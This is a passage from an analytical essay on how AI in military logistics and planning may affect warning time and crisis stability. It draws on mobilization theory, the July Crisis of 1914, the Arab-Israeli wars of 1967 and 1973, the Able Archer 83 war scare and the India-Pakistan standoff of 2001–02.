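Mobilization usually proceeds in stages, and each stage shifts the balance of power. Travlos draws on Ahmer Tarar's finding that a state may attack to stop mobilization if it expects the next stage to overturn any deal it makes now. Faster software might remove some stages, and with them some chances to talk, but it would also make the remaining stages larger.

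Speed also affects how outsiders judge intentions. Travlos could not observe leaders' motives, so he inferred them from the time between mobilization and war. Wars between 1900 and 1930 followed mobilization by 15 days on average, and Travlos counted cases well below that as preparation for war rather than bargaining. Intelligence analysts may similarly infer that a force that gets ready in four days is about to attack. But if the force always gets ready in four days, its speed is not evidence of an imminent attack.

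If predictive maintenance and automated supply keep most of a force ready all year, its government has paid for that readiness before a dispute begins, so a rival can't infer from the spending how much the government cares about the dispute. Readiness still improves the force's chance of winning and strengthens the government's incentive to fight. The rival sees the same full hangars in a quiet month as on the eve of an attack. To show resolve, the government would need to do something else, such as call up civilians or commit itself in public.

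A state that could mobilize faster would also find it harder to reassure others. Sending troops back to barracks is a much smaller concession if they can return in four days instead of a month.

### Leaders whose mobilization failed

Weak states sometimes mobilize against a stronger neighbour without expecting to win. They hope the great powers will step in to prevent a war and force the neighbour to give something up. Travlos calls this "compellence via proxy" and asks why some leaders can back down when it fails while others end up in a war they are likely to lose.

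Travlos studied six Balkan mobilizations, only one of which worked. In 1880 Greece mobilized to make the Ottoman Empire hand over Thessaly, which the great powers had already awarded to Greece, and the powers made the Ottomans comply. Three others ended in retreat. The powers made Greece back down in 1878 and blockaded its coast after it mobilized in 1885. Serbia mobilized after Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, but gave way when Russia would not fight for it without French and British support.

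The remaining two ended in defeat. In 1885, King Milan of Serbia wanted compensation for the union of two Bulgarian principalities. He mobilized only 32,000 of a possible 135,000 men, partly to avoid provoking the Ottomans. When the powers refused to compensate Serbia, he attacked anyway and lost. Greece went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1897, almost two months after mobilizing, and lost to an enemy that had mobilized only part of its army.

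Travlos suspected that the explanation lay in domestic politics. Mobilization strengthens hardliners, and the supporters a government depends on want compensation for their losses. Travlos expected leaders to back down more easily if they could replace those supporters, and backing down to be hardest when the group was medium-sized. Among 68 mobilizations since 1816, war was slightly more common when the group was medium-sized, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Balkan cases showed no clear pattern either. A nationalist society pushed the Greek government towards war in 1897, but Serbia's leaders faced similar pressure in 1909 and backed down. The measures were rough, and Travlos had to guess at motives, so domestic politics may still matter in ways the study missed.

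If sunk costs make it harder for leaders to retreat, cheaper mobilization should make retreat easier, since they have less to recoup. But mobilization has been rare partly because it is expensive. A government that can mobilize at little cost may try the gamble more often, and the Balkan record suggests that the gamble will usually fail.

### A simple model of warning

Mobilization also gives a rival time to prepare, provided that the rival notices. Suppose that an attack needs P days of preparation, that the defender recognizes it after d days, and that the defender then needs R days to respond. The defender has P − d days of warning, so the number of days for which it is unready is

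R − (P − d)

when this is positive. If the result is negative, the defender is ready early.

If an attacker needs 30 days to prepare (P = 30) and the defender recognizes the preparations after 10 (d = 10), the defender has 20 days of warning. A defender that needs 15 days to respond (R = 15) is then ready five days early. If the attacker uses support AI to prepare in 22 days and to disguise the preparations, so that the defender recognizes them only after 14, the defender has eight days of warning and is ready seven days late. If AI also cuts the defender's response time to eight days, the defender is ready just in time.

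An attacker might hide its preparations by spreading repairs and deliveries over months or by randomizing supply routes. Some preparations are harder to spread out, such as stockpiling extra blood, which spoils within weeks.

| Who uses the software, and for what | P | d | R | Defender is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 10 | 15 | 5 days early |
| Attacker prepares faster | 22 | 10 | 15 | 3 days late |
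| Attacker prepares faster and hides it | 22 | 14 | 15 | 7 days late |
| Same attacker, defender responds faster | 22 | 14 | 8 | just in time |
| Same attacker, defender recognizes sooner | 22 | 7 | 15 | just in time |
| Only the defender has it, for both purposes | 30 | 7 | 8 | 15 days early |

Saving a day on recognition helps the defender as much as saving a day on response. When both sides need the same time to get ready, P and R cancel and the gap equals d. This is why the first-strike window in the earlier two-state example stayed at two days once both had the software. If two rivals have equally good support AI, the danger of surprise depends on how well each hides its own preparations and recognizes the other's.

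In the extreme case, the attacker is constantly ready. It needs no preparation, so the defender has nothing to recognize before the attack and is unready for all of its R days of preparation. Cutting R from 15 to 8 shortens this period but can't eliminate it. To do that, the defender has to be constantly ready as well, and then neither government gets any warning from the other's movements.

In *Study in Indications Methodology*, a Cold War article on the US National Indications Center, Ramsey and Boerner distinguished strategic warning from tactical warning. Analysts can give strategic warning before an attack starts, by estimating the enemy's intentions as well as its actions. Tactical warning comes from detection devices once the attack is under way, and leaves a few hours at most. If an attacker needs no visible preparation, analysts lose much of the evidence for strategic warning, and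 the defender has to rely on tactical warning.

The formula assumes that the defender starts to respond as soon as it recognizes the threat. But its leaders must also decide whether to respond, and their response may look like preparation for an attack. Software that speeds up the response may also shorten the time the defender needs to prepare an attack. If that time falls from 30 days to 22, a neighbour that takes 10 days to notice the preparations and 15 to respond will be three days late, although nobody meant to threaten it.

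### AI that reads the signs

Defenders are also buying AI, which is the strongest reason to doubt that support AI will reduce warning. Poland's military has ordered software that analyses satellite radar images, according to Adamowski (2026), in *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery*. Taiwan signed a contract in 2026 for a system that can search about 100 square kilometres of satellite images in minutes for ships, aircraft and missile launchers. It will also flag changes from earlier images. Taiwanese officials expect it to improve strategic warning considerably, according to 楊 (2026), in *國軍引進AI衛星影像自動辨識系統 分析百平方公里機艦動態只要「幾分鐘」*.

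周 (2026), in *1000多万元人民币，台湾就想让AI看清解放军动态？*, a commentary from the mainland Chinese outlet Guancha, explains that such a system is useful for monitoring many sites at once. Recognizing one warship in a port is easy, but few armies have enough analysts to watch hundreds of airfields, ports and missile sites and notice what has changed since yesterday. However, the software can analyse only the images that satellites take. If aircraft gather at eight in the morning and the next satellite passes in the afternoon, reading its images in two minutes instead of two hours does not recover the time lost before the pass. Thick cloud also blocks the view of optical satellites, though not of those that use radar.

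Faster reading of images therefore shortens only part of d. The rest is the wait for an image and the time people take to agree on what it means.

*EarthSight* (2025) proposes a satellite intelligence system that aims to shorten the time before an important image reaches the ground. The system gives high priority to departures from normal activity, such as the Russian arms build-up at Yelnya, and low priority to a lone container ship on its usual route. This ranking makes sense against an army that gathers all at once. But an army that moves its supplies in small loads may look like ordinary traffic, and one that is always ready raises the level of activity that counts as normal.

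An attacker's preparations may be visible in activity that its logistics software doesn't affect, such as the behaviour of its satellites. Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, trained models on five years of data to learn how Russian satellites normally behave, then looked for unusual behaviour in the six months before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Because they study the run-up to a single war, their results can't show how often similar anomalies occur when no war follows.

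Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, interviewed officials, academics and companies in the United States and Britain. They found no system that could reliably predict when a crisis would break out, and thought AI more useful for tracking signs of risk. Among the obstacles they describe, impulsive decisions by leaders and data hidden or falsified by an adversary would hamper even a much better model. They still expect that even a slightly earlier alert could let a government act in time.

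The balance also depends on which side gets which tools first. Chao and Bresnick found in *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* (2026) that Taiwan's armed forces were only starting to adopt AI in mid-2026. In the table's terms, such a state risks facing an attacker with a shorter P before its own d and R have improved.

More alerts also mean more false alarms. Suppose a tool flags nine in ten real attack preparations and one in twenty harmless exercises, and there are 100 harmless exercises for every real preparation. Only about 15 percent of its alarms would then be real. If it wrongly flagged one exercise in a hundred, the figure would rise to 47 percent, so most alarms would still be false. CSET warns that officials can misread a rival's signals when they lack the context to judge its capabilities, and Jervis thought decision-makers tend to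 see what they expect and to overestimate how hostile an opponent's intentions are. An official who already fears an attack may therefore believe a false alarm.

A defender can use an earlier alert either to respond sooner or to check whether an attack is really coming. If AI recognizes the preparations after seven days instead of 14, a defender that responds at once closes the seven-day gap in the example. A defender that spends those seven days checking is still seven days late if the attack is real, but it is less likely to mobilize against an exercise and frighten its neighbour into mobilizing too.

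## Railways, timetables and the July Crisis of 1914

On 28 June 1914 an assassin shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and by 4 August every great power in Europe except Italy was at war. No government had gained a decisive new weapon that summer, but the general staffs were alarmed by how many days each army needed to call up its reservists and carry them to the frontier by train. The July Crisis is the best-documented case in which historians blame a war on support technology and planning, though they disagree about how much these contributed.

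### How mobilization by rail worked

In peacetime the continental powers kept only part of their armies under arms. When a government ordered mobilization, reservists left their jobs, reported to a muster station, collected their weapons and boarded trains to the frontier. Mobilization could multiply an army's strength in two weeks. Staff officers wrote the timetables years in advance because so many trains had to share a few lines.

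Some armies mobilized faster than others. HuffPost's *The lamps are going out all over Europe* explains that French recruits typically took one train to the muster station and another to the front, so French mobilization was at least two to three days slower than German mobilization. Some Russian muster stations were 200 miles behind the front, in a country with few paved roads.

German planners relied on these differences. They expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Under the plan named after Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the General Staff, most of the army would march through Belgium, around the French border fortresses, defeat France before Russia was ready, and then turn east.

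The route ran through Liège, a Belgian fortress city with a railway junction whose bridges and tunnels the Germans needed intact. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the General Staff in 1914, had written before the war that the advance would hardly be possible without Liège, and that only an immediate surprise attack could take it before the Belgians fortified the gaps between its forts. According to Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, German units therefore had orders to attack Luxembourg and Belgium as soon as the government ordered mobilization, long before it was complete. So Germany could not mobilize and then wait. The planners kept the Liège attack so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know about it, and the Kaiser may not have either.

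### Who knew what, and when

Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the assassination and, with German backing, sent it an ultimatum on 23 July. Russia supported Serbia, and France supported Russia. The table lists the military steps that followed, mostly with the times Van Evera gives.

| Date | Step | When the other side knew |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 July | Russia sends out orders for preparatory measures, from 4 p.m. to 3:26 a.m. | Berlin gets first reports early on 26 July; German intelligence is sure by 4 p.m. on 27 July |
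| 25–27 July | France starts preparatory measures and twice expands them | Germany finds out about two days late |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia; Russia says that it will mobilize against Austria-Hungary | At once |
| 29 July | Russia orders this partial mobilization; Germany takes preliminary measures | At once; Germany warns France of its own measures |
| 30 July, 6 p.m. | Russia orders general mobilization | Rumours reach Berlin late that night; confirmation comes at 11:45 a.m. on 31 July |
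| 31 July, 1 p.m. | Germany orders preliminary mobilization, then sends ultimatums to Russia and France | At once |
| 1 August | Germany orders full mobilization, declares war on Russia and enters Luxembourg | At once |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France | At once |

Governments usually picked up signs of a rival's secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond in another day or two. Van Evera concludes that a government could gain at most about two to four days by mobilizing first. The French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day of delay. At that rate, mobilizing first was worth at most 20 to 48 miles.

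Leaders did not know that the gap was so short. Russian intelligence had missed an Austrian mobilization on Russia's border in 1912. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, believed that Germany could quietly call up many of its reservists by sending them personal notices. In the warning model described earlier, he overestimated d, the number of days before one side recognizes the other's preparations, which made waiting look more dangerous than it was.

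Sazonov also hoped to hide Russia's own general mobilization, apparently not realizing that the army would announce it on posters. On the morning of 31 July the German ambassador brought one of the red posters to the Russian foreign ministry.

### Did the timetables drive the decisions?

The historian Barbara Tuchman wrote in 1962 that heads of state tried to back away from war but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Van Evera thinks the schedules had this power only because soldiers and politicians across Europe believed attackers held the advantage, a belief he calls the cult of the offensive. Rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders, but the French general Ferdinand Foch argued that faster-firing guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attacked 1,000 and everyone fired ten times a minute instead of once, the attackers' surplus of bullets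 would grow from 1,000 a minute to 10,000.

If leaders had understood how strong defenders were, a rival's two-day lead would have worried them much less. Instead, a Russian minister warned that delay would lead to "a certain catastrophe". Van Evera attributes the war only partly to such fears, calling it pre-emptive "in some modest measure".

In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), the political scientist Jack Snyder traces the war plans to the biases and institutional interests of the general staffs. He argues that offensive plans bring an army more money, prestige and freedom from civilian control, and are easier to prepare because the attacker chooses where to fight. He also argues that Germany was short of troops mainly because Schlieffen's plan was too ambitious. The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan* contrasts this with the historian Terence Holmes's view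 that Schlieffen himself ruled out such an offensive if Russia was strong enough to open a second front. If Holmes is right, Moltke departed from Schlieffen's thinking when he gambled on the offensive in 1914.

Scott Sagan objected in 1986 that the offensive plans made political sense. Knowledge Should Be Free's *1914 Revisited* (2021) summarizes his case. Each power had an exposed ally that it could help only by attacking. Russia had to threaten Austria-Hungary to protect Serbia, France had to threaten Germany to protect Russia, and Germany had to threaten Russia to protect Austria-Hungary. Defensive plans would probably have made the crisis easier to contain, but they would also have left these allies without help, as France's defensive strategy left its Eastern European allies to Hitler in 1938 and 1939.

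Sagan attributes Germany's haste to particular circumstances: Russia mobilized slowly, Liège was vulnerable, and nobody knew whether Britain would fight. He also points out that the Schlieffen plan nearly succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only believers in a "cult of the offensive" would have recommended it. Van Evera had argued two years earlier that the plan came close only because the French launched a foolish offensive of their own.

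Both men accept that the plans, once they existed, made it harder to stop. Marc Trachtenberg questions even this in the opening essay of Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017). He argues that Russia's leaders knew how dangerous their preparatory measures were, since they tried to hide them. They also understood that Germany, whose strategy relied on speed, could not wait while Russia prepared. They went ahead because they had decided to stand by Serbia even if that meant war.

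Trachtenberg concedes that Russia's general mobilization cut off negotiations that might otherwise have succeeded, but he argues that those negotiations began only because the military measures had made war likely. Bethmann had assumed the Russians were bluffing. When he learned of their partial mobilization he changed course, and at 3 a.m. on 30 July he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. As in Slantchev's model, mobilization worked as a signal, but it also used up the time the other side needed to act on that signal.

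Other historians go further. Herwig (2011), in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, shows that about a dozen people or fewer in each country decided on war, and that they recognized the risk of a much larger one. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, denies that German leaders lost control of events or attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first. Dale Copeland, answering Trachtenberg, calls the order of the mobilizations a distraction, because he believes Germany preferred a continental war to a local one that merely punished Serbia.

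Governments' actions in the last week of July support the sceptics to some extent. Leaders who believed that every hour counted would have mobilized as soon as their generals asked. Bethmann instead waited until Russia had ordered general mobilization, so that Russia would look like the aggressor, and the Prussian war ministry was indignant at the lost day. France put off full mobilization until after the German ultimatums for a similar reason. The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, even thought that Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after its rivals and still finish before them.

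The timetables mattered more at the end, once Germany knew of Russia's general mobilization. Levy concluded that war was already likely when the archduke died, and that leaders had limited room to manoeuvre, which shrank as the crisis went on. That seems a fair middle position. The railways left leaders little time to reconsider, though they did not give anyone a reason to want war.

### Partial mobilization in Russia

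Twice in the last days of the crisis, a ruler wanted a smaller or different war than the one his generals had planned, and they told him that the railways made it impossible. If the generals were right, better planning tools could have given the ruler more choices.

On 28 July Russia announced that it would mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone. The civilians hoped this would show Vienna that Russia was serious without threatening Germany. The generals then told them that no such plan existed. The war minister warned the Tsar that after a partial mobilization it would take a long time to restore the conditions for any further one, and the chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, told Sazonov that general mobilization could not follow a partial one. This left a choice between general mobilization and backing down. The Tsar at first refused general mobilization, but his advisers changed his mind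 on 30 July.

If the army could have rewritten its railway timetable overnight, Russia might have had another choice. But the generals had their own reasons for not preparing a partial mobilization. They expected Germany to attack if Russia fought Austria-Hungary, and a partial mobilization would have left the German frontier open. Van Evera suspects that they never prepared the option because civilians might have used it, and that they exaggerated the difficulties for the same reason. He admits that he has little direct evidence, and historians disagree about whether the generals exaggerated.

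It is also unclear whether a partial mobilization would have kept Germany out. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told Russia on 29 July that Germany would have to mobilize even if Russia did so only against Austria-Hungary. Van Evera thinks that Germany decided to attack when it heard of the partial mobilization. Trachtenberg's evidence suggests otherwise, since Bethmann responded to the same news by putting pressure on Vienna.

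Russia ordered general mobilization about fifteen hours after Bethmann's demand. If Russia had had a workable plan for partial mobilization, the Tsar might have put off the general order for another day or two. The delay could have mattered, because Britain was only beginning to make serious proposals. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was prepared to tell France and Russia that Britain would not support them if they rejected a reasonable German offer. By then Berlin knew that Russia was mobilizing everywhere.

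### The Kaiser's request on 1 August

On the afternoon of 1 August, after Germany had ordered mobilization, its ambassador in London reported that Britain might stay neutral and keep France out of the war too. The Kaiser, Wilhelm II, asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised", and that the Kaiser would get a disorganized mob without supplies. The report turned out to be a misunderstanding, and that night the Kaiser allowed the western advance to go ahead.

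After the war, Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the General Staff's railway section, took Moltke's answer as an insult to his old office. He published a book of schedules to prove that the railways could have carried four of Germany's seven armies east by 15 August. Tuchman recounts this in *The Guns of August*, and Van Evera agrees that German soldiers exaggerated the difficulty.

Staabs had years to work out the schedules that Moltke would have needed that evening. Present-day planning software might shorten such work to hours. But Moltke lacked the option in 1914 mainly because he had dropped the plan for an eastern deployment, which the General Staff had kept up to date until 1913. Faster software does not help if nobody wants to maintain an alternative plan.

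A quick answer would also have been dangerous. The Kaiser wanted to turn his army around because of a mistaken telegram. With a schedule at hand, he could have sent most of the army east before anyone corrected the mistake, while France was mobilizing behind it. Van Evera would still prefer that outcome, because he believes Germany could have defended itself in the west and the war might then have stayed in Eastern Europe. By that evening, however, Germany had already committed itself to war with Russia, so a new timetable could have limited the war but not prevented it.

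In both cases the ruler could not check what his generals told him. Software could change this if civilian leaders could use it to ask for options that their generals disliked. If only the military staff could use it, leaders would depend on the staff as the Tsar did, and a computer-generated claim that something is impossible might be harder to challenge than a general's word.

### Russia's growth as a motive for war

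Germany's leaders also worried about the next three years. Russia had begun a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent over four years and was building railways in Poland to bring its troops to the German frontier sooner. Germany planned to defeat France while Russia was still mobilizing, so each day the new lines saved Russia would leave Germany one day less for the campaign in the west.

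Bethmann said on 7 July that Germany's position would become untenable once Russia had finished its railway lines. Jagow wrote on 18 July that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not avoid the conflict "if the conflict should offer itself". According to Jagow, Moltke had asked him in May to provoke a war soon, while Germany could still win it. This reasoning is close to Powell's case of a state that attacks before its rival grows stronger.

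The evidence for a preventive motive has weak points. Jagow described his talk with Moltke only after the war, and Bethmann's best-known admission, that the war was "in a certain sense" preventive, dates from 1918. Both men knew by then how badly things had gone. The historians Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that Bethmann was thinking in preventive terms. Fritz Fischer's stronger claim, that Germany decided on war at a meeting in December 1912, has lost almost all its supporters. But Jagow's telegram and Bethmann's remark about the railways both date from July 1914, and it is hard to read them without seeing some preventive motive.

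Trachtenberg finds similar thinking in France. On 30 July General Édouard de Castelnau wrote that France would never have a better strategic opportunity. Stephen Schuker replies in the same forum that in France and Russia such ideas were largely confined to soldiers, who had much less influence there than in Germany.

In theory, Germany could also have spent more on defence instead of going to war. The historian Niall Ferguson calculates that it spent only 3.5 percent of its national income on defence and could have afforded more, but its domestic politics and institutions prevented this. The people who made the decision in 1914 did not believe they had that option.

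They did not all expect an easy victory, either. Moltke had predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting, and he was hardly more confident in 1914. A government may therefore start a preventive war without thinking its chances are good, if it expects them to get worse soon.

### Where the comparison with software holds and where it fails

The Russian railways are the closest parallel to AI in military maintenance, logistics and planning. They were not weapons, and Russia could have used them to defend itself, but they threatened Germany, whose war plan relied on Russia mobilizing slowly. Today, a state that hopes to win a regional war before a distant power can ship in reinforcements would be in a similar position. Software that speeds up those reinforcements could frighten it more than a new missile would.

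The general staffs' beliefs about railways also mattered more than what railways did. Railways helped defenders bring up reserves, but the staffs treated them mainly as a means of attack. A rival could make the same mistake about repair software, even if it mostly helps a force recover after being attacked.

German officers could watch Russia build track and estimate that it would be finished in 1916 or 1917, which gave them a deadline for a preventive war. No foreign government can estimate such a date for a rival's maintenance software. Without a deadline, leaders have less reason to go to war in a particular year, though they may suspect that the software is already a threat.

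Mobilization in 1914 turned a peacetime army into one several times larger, whereas support AI gets more out of existing forces, so its gains are probably much smaller too. Mobilization led straight to war because the German mobilization plan included the capture of Liège. A faster supply system has that effect only if planners tie an attack to it, so a rival's war plans deserve more attention than its software.

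The largest difference from 1914 is nuclear retaliation. Germany's leaders thought in 1914 that they could still avoid defeat if they fought at once. A lead of two to four days offers no such hope against a state whose nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, because missile submarines already at sea can retaliate without reservists being called up or moved by rail.

Scholars have drawn opposite lessons about nuclear weapons from 1914. Some who accept the "cult of the offensive" explanation of the war argue that nuclear powers should avoid forces designed to destroy the other side's weapons, because such forces reward whoever strikes first. Sagan argued that these forces make a promise to defend allies more believable. Faster logistics raises the same problem for conventional forces. A state that can reach a distant ally in days may deter an attack on that ally, but may also give the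 attacker a reason to move before help arrives.

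## Warning and mobilization in crises since 1945

### How rare pre-emptive wars are

Few wars seem to have begun because one side feared a first strike. The political scientist Dan Reiter reviewed the interstate wars since 1816 in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) and counted only three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. That is about one every 60 years, and disputes over the July Crisis make the First World War a doubtful case. Even if support AI doubled the rate, there would be about one such war every 30 years.

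Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated a much higher figure: 29 percent of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 were pre-emptive or preventive (19 to 33 percent, depending on the coding rules). Instead of studying the decisions themselves, he used databases that label some states as wanting to change the status quo, and assumed that a state content with the status quo attacks one of these only because it feels threatened. The databases do not record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so he could not separate pre-emptive wars from preventive ones. The two counts are compatible if most of his wars were preventive. He also found that the states that started these wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked. Improved readiness in a strong state may therefore worry its weaker rivals most.

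A first-strike advantage can do harm without causing a pre-emptive war. Fearon argued that it narrows the range of peaceful settlements. It also encourages secrecy, because a government that hopes to gain from surprise cannot announce what would make it fight. Some scholars consider this secrecy the main harm.

China's behaviour in 1950 fits this argument. On 3 October it openly warned the United States not to send troops into North Korea. The American-led forces crossed the border anyway, and by the middle of the month they were strung out along mountain roads. Mao Zedong saw that a surprise attack could destroy them and dropped his plan to hold defensive positions. He told colleagues that China would "only act, not talk", and Beijing issued just one more vague warning before it attacked on 26 November. American officials took the silence to mean that the earlier warnings had been a bluff,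 and kept advancing. A clearer warning might have stopped them, but China would have lost the advantage of surprise.

Pottinger and Turpin (2024), two former White House officials, argue in *The Myth of Accidental Wars* that no war starts by accident. They point out that the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of a Chinese fighter with an American spy plane in 2001 killed people without creating a serious possibility of war. But neither government was mobilizing at the time, so these incidents are weak evidence about crises in which both sides are preparing to fight.

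### Israel in 1967

On 14 May 1967 Egypt began moving troops into the Sinai desert, and about a week later it closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reservists and waited for three weeks. The wait strained Israel far more than Egypt. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could move his regular army without disturbing daily life, but Israel's wartime army consisted mainly of reservists. The Israeli journalist Uri Avnery described how they disappeared from offices, factories and coffee shops. According to the historian Michael Oren, the economy staggered, army morale fell, and soldiers' wives and mothers protested in favour of going to war.

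The cost of mobilization did not force Israel to attack at once in 1967. On 28 May the foreign minister, Abba Eban, reported that the American president wanted Israel to leave the crisis to diplomacy. Some generals scoffed at the delay, but Prime Minister Levi Eshkol persuaded them to wait. The government then sent some reservists home to ease the burden on the economy, according to the Israeli Ministry of Defense's *The Waiting Period*.

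On 30 May King Hussein of Jordan signed a defence pact with Nasser. The Israeli historian Ami Gluska thinks the pact made the Israeli government cut the wait short. Israeli intelligence also began to receive hints that Washington objected less strongly to an Israeli attack. On 5 June Israel bombed Egypt's airfields and destroyed about two-thirds of the Egyptian air force, while losing about a tenth of its own smaller force. Mobilization costs limited how long Israel could wait, but the pact and the change in Washington's position explain the timing of the attack better.

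Striking first did give an advantage in 1967, but Israel may have been wrong about Egypt's plans. Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, had argued that it would be fatal to let Egypt strike first. Shlaim (1976) writes in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* that an Israeli first strike was part of Nasser's strategy, which suggests that Egypt meant to absorb one. According to an essay from the Carnegie Council, a government can rarely be sure whether an enemy's preparations are aggressive or merely precautionary.

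Support AI might have made it easier for Israel to wait. If Israel could have recalled its army in a day, it could have sent more reservists home, provided that it trusted its warning. But support work was also one reason the first strike succeeded. Israeli ground crews could refuel and rearm a jet in about ten minutes, so the same aircraft attacked Egyptian bases several times that morning. Software that made these crews even faster would have increased the advantage of striking first.

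### Israel in 1973

In May 1973 Egypt seemed to be preparing to attack across the Suez Canal. Israel's military intelligence thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered a partial mobilization. No attack came. The call-up had been expensive, and the intelligence officers who had doubted the danger gained authority. Egypt may only have postponed its plans, so the alarm may not have been entirely false.

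By October the evidence was much stronger. On the Golan Heights, Syria had 850 tanks in forward positions, up from 250 six months earlier, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, up from two in May, according to an account excerpted on the annotation site Hypothesis. But Egypt had announced an exercise, Tahrir 41, for 1 to 7 October. Aryeh Shalev, a senior intelligence officer, told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the exercise explained the Egyptian build-up, and reminded her that his department had been right in May. The Soviet Union had also used an exercise as cover before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, as The Jewish Chronicle notes.

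On 5 October 1973, five of Israeli military intelligence's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but ministers still received an estimate that played down the danger. According to Shlaim, the commission that investigated the failure put most of the blame on the director of military intelligence. Faster analysis of photographs would probably not have helped, because it would only have added to the evidence he was already discounting.

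Israel received a warning from an Egyptian informant just after midnight on 6 October 1973. The attack began at about two that afternoon, and the army did not finish mobilizing until 9 October. Israel had about half a day of warning and needed three days to respond, so by the warning-gap formula it was unready for about two and a half days. If software had cut the call-up to one day, the gap would have been about half a day.

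Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, writes that the army proposed mobilization too late. Commanders believed the Arab armies were only exercising, and they feared that total mobilization would lead to escalation. After the experience in May, the cost of a call-up must also have influenced them.

A government should mobilize when the probability of attack exceeds the cost of the call-up divided by the loss it would prevent. If a call-up costs 1 unit and being caught unprepared costs 50 units more than being ready, the threshold is 2 percent. If software halves the cost of the call-up, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and a false alarm is less likely to discourage the government from responding to the next warning.

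But if each call-up also does an expected harm of 2 by frightening the neighbours, the threshold is 6 percent without the software and 5 percent with it. The software makes little difference because it does not reduce the fear of escalation, and an army that can assemble in a day may frighten its neighbours more.

Israel's ministers also decided not to strike first on 6 October, although they knew by then that an attack was coming. They worried about losing American support. This is evidence for Reiter's view that political consequences can deter a government from pre-empting even when it has a strong military reason to do so.

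### RYAN and Able Archer 83

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, started a programme called RYAN to find early signs of a Western nuclear attack. It told its officers abroad to watch for support activity as well as weapons. In London they were to look for changes in the number of lighted windows at night and in the price of blood at donor centres, although, as the Nuclear Museum points out, British donors were not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later wrote that the operation was sometimes farcical.

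According to Warrior Maven, Soviet intelligence had a computer program called VRYAN, created in 1979, that assessed the risk of an American first strike from a broad range of military, political and economic indicators. More computing power would not have made up for a badly chosen indicator such as the price of blood.

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which staffs practised the release of nuclear weapons. On paper, the forces moved through several alert phases to a general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads, according to the National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015). The staffs also tried out new release procedures, and participants several times mistakenly called bomber flights nuclear "strikes". The National Security Archive found that these features matched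 signs of attack that Soviet intelligence had already defined. At least some Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

American agencies disagreed about how serious the scare was. An official editorial note published by the National Security Archive quotes reporting from the time that Moscow did not seem to expect war soon, despite its propaganda. But in June 1984 CIA director William Casey sent President Ronald Reagan a memorandum describing "a rather stunning array of indicators", and Reagan called the events "really scary". A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Some historians still doubt that nuclear war was close.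 These views are partly compatible, since Soviet leaders could have been frightened without being about to attack.

During NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise, Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, advised against responding to unusual activity by Warsaw Pact forces. The activity ended when the exercise did. A quick American alert would have given Soviet intelligence a real sign of danger in addition to the mistaken ones.

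Faster Western preparations would probably have made the 1983 war scare worse. Leonid Brezhnev had died in 1982 and his successor, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill, so Soviet officials already doubted that their leaders could decide in time if an attack came. Less visible support would have removed some of the false signs of an attack. But if the KGB had known that NATO could prepare out of sight, seeing little activity at the British defence ministry at night would not have reassured it.

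AI in support roles could also create new false signs of mobilization. A squadron that uses predictive maintenance might receive a sudden delivery of engines when nobody is planning an operation, and a foreign intelligence service with an old list of indicators could mistake the delivery for preparation.

### India and Pakistan in 2001–02

On 13 December 2001 five gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed militant groups based in Pakistan, and on 15 December it ordered Operation Parakram, its largest mobilization since the 1971 war. CLAWS's *Coercive Diplomacy* (2025), a monograph from an Indian military think tank, reports that nobody knew whether it would lead to war. The army chief believed it would, but the cabinet's security committee included "hawks, doves and realists". Pakistan could not have learned India's intentions from the mobilization, because India's own leaders had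 not agreed on them.

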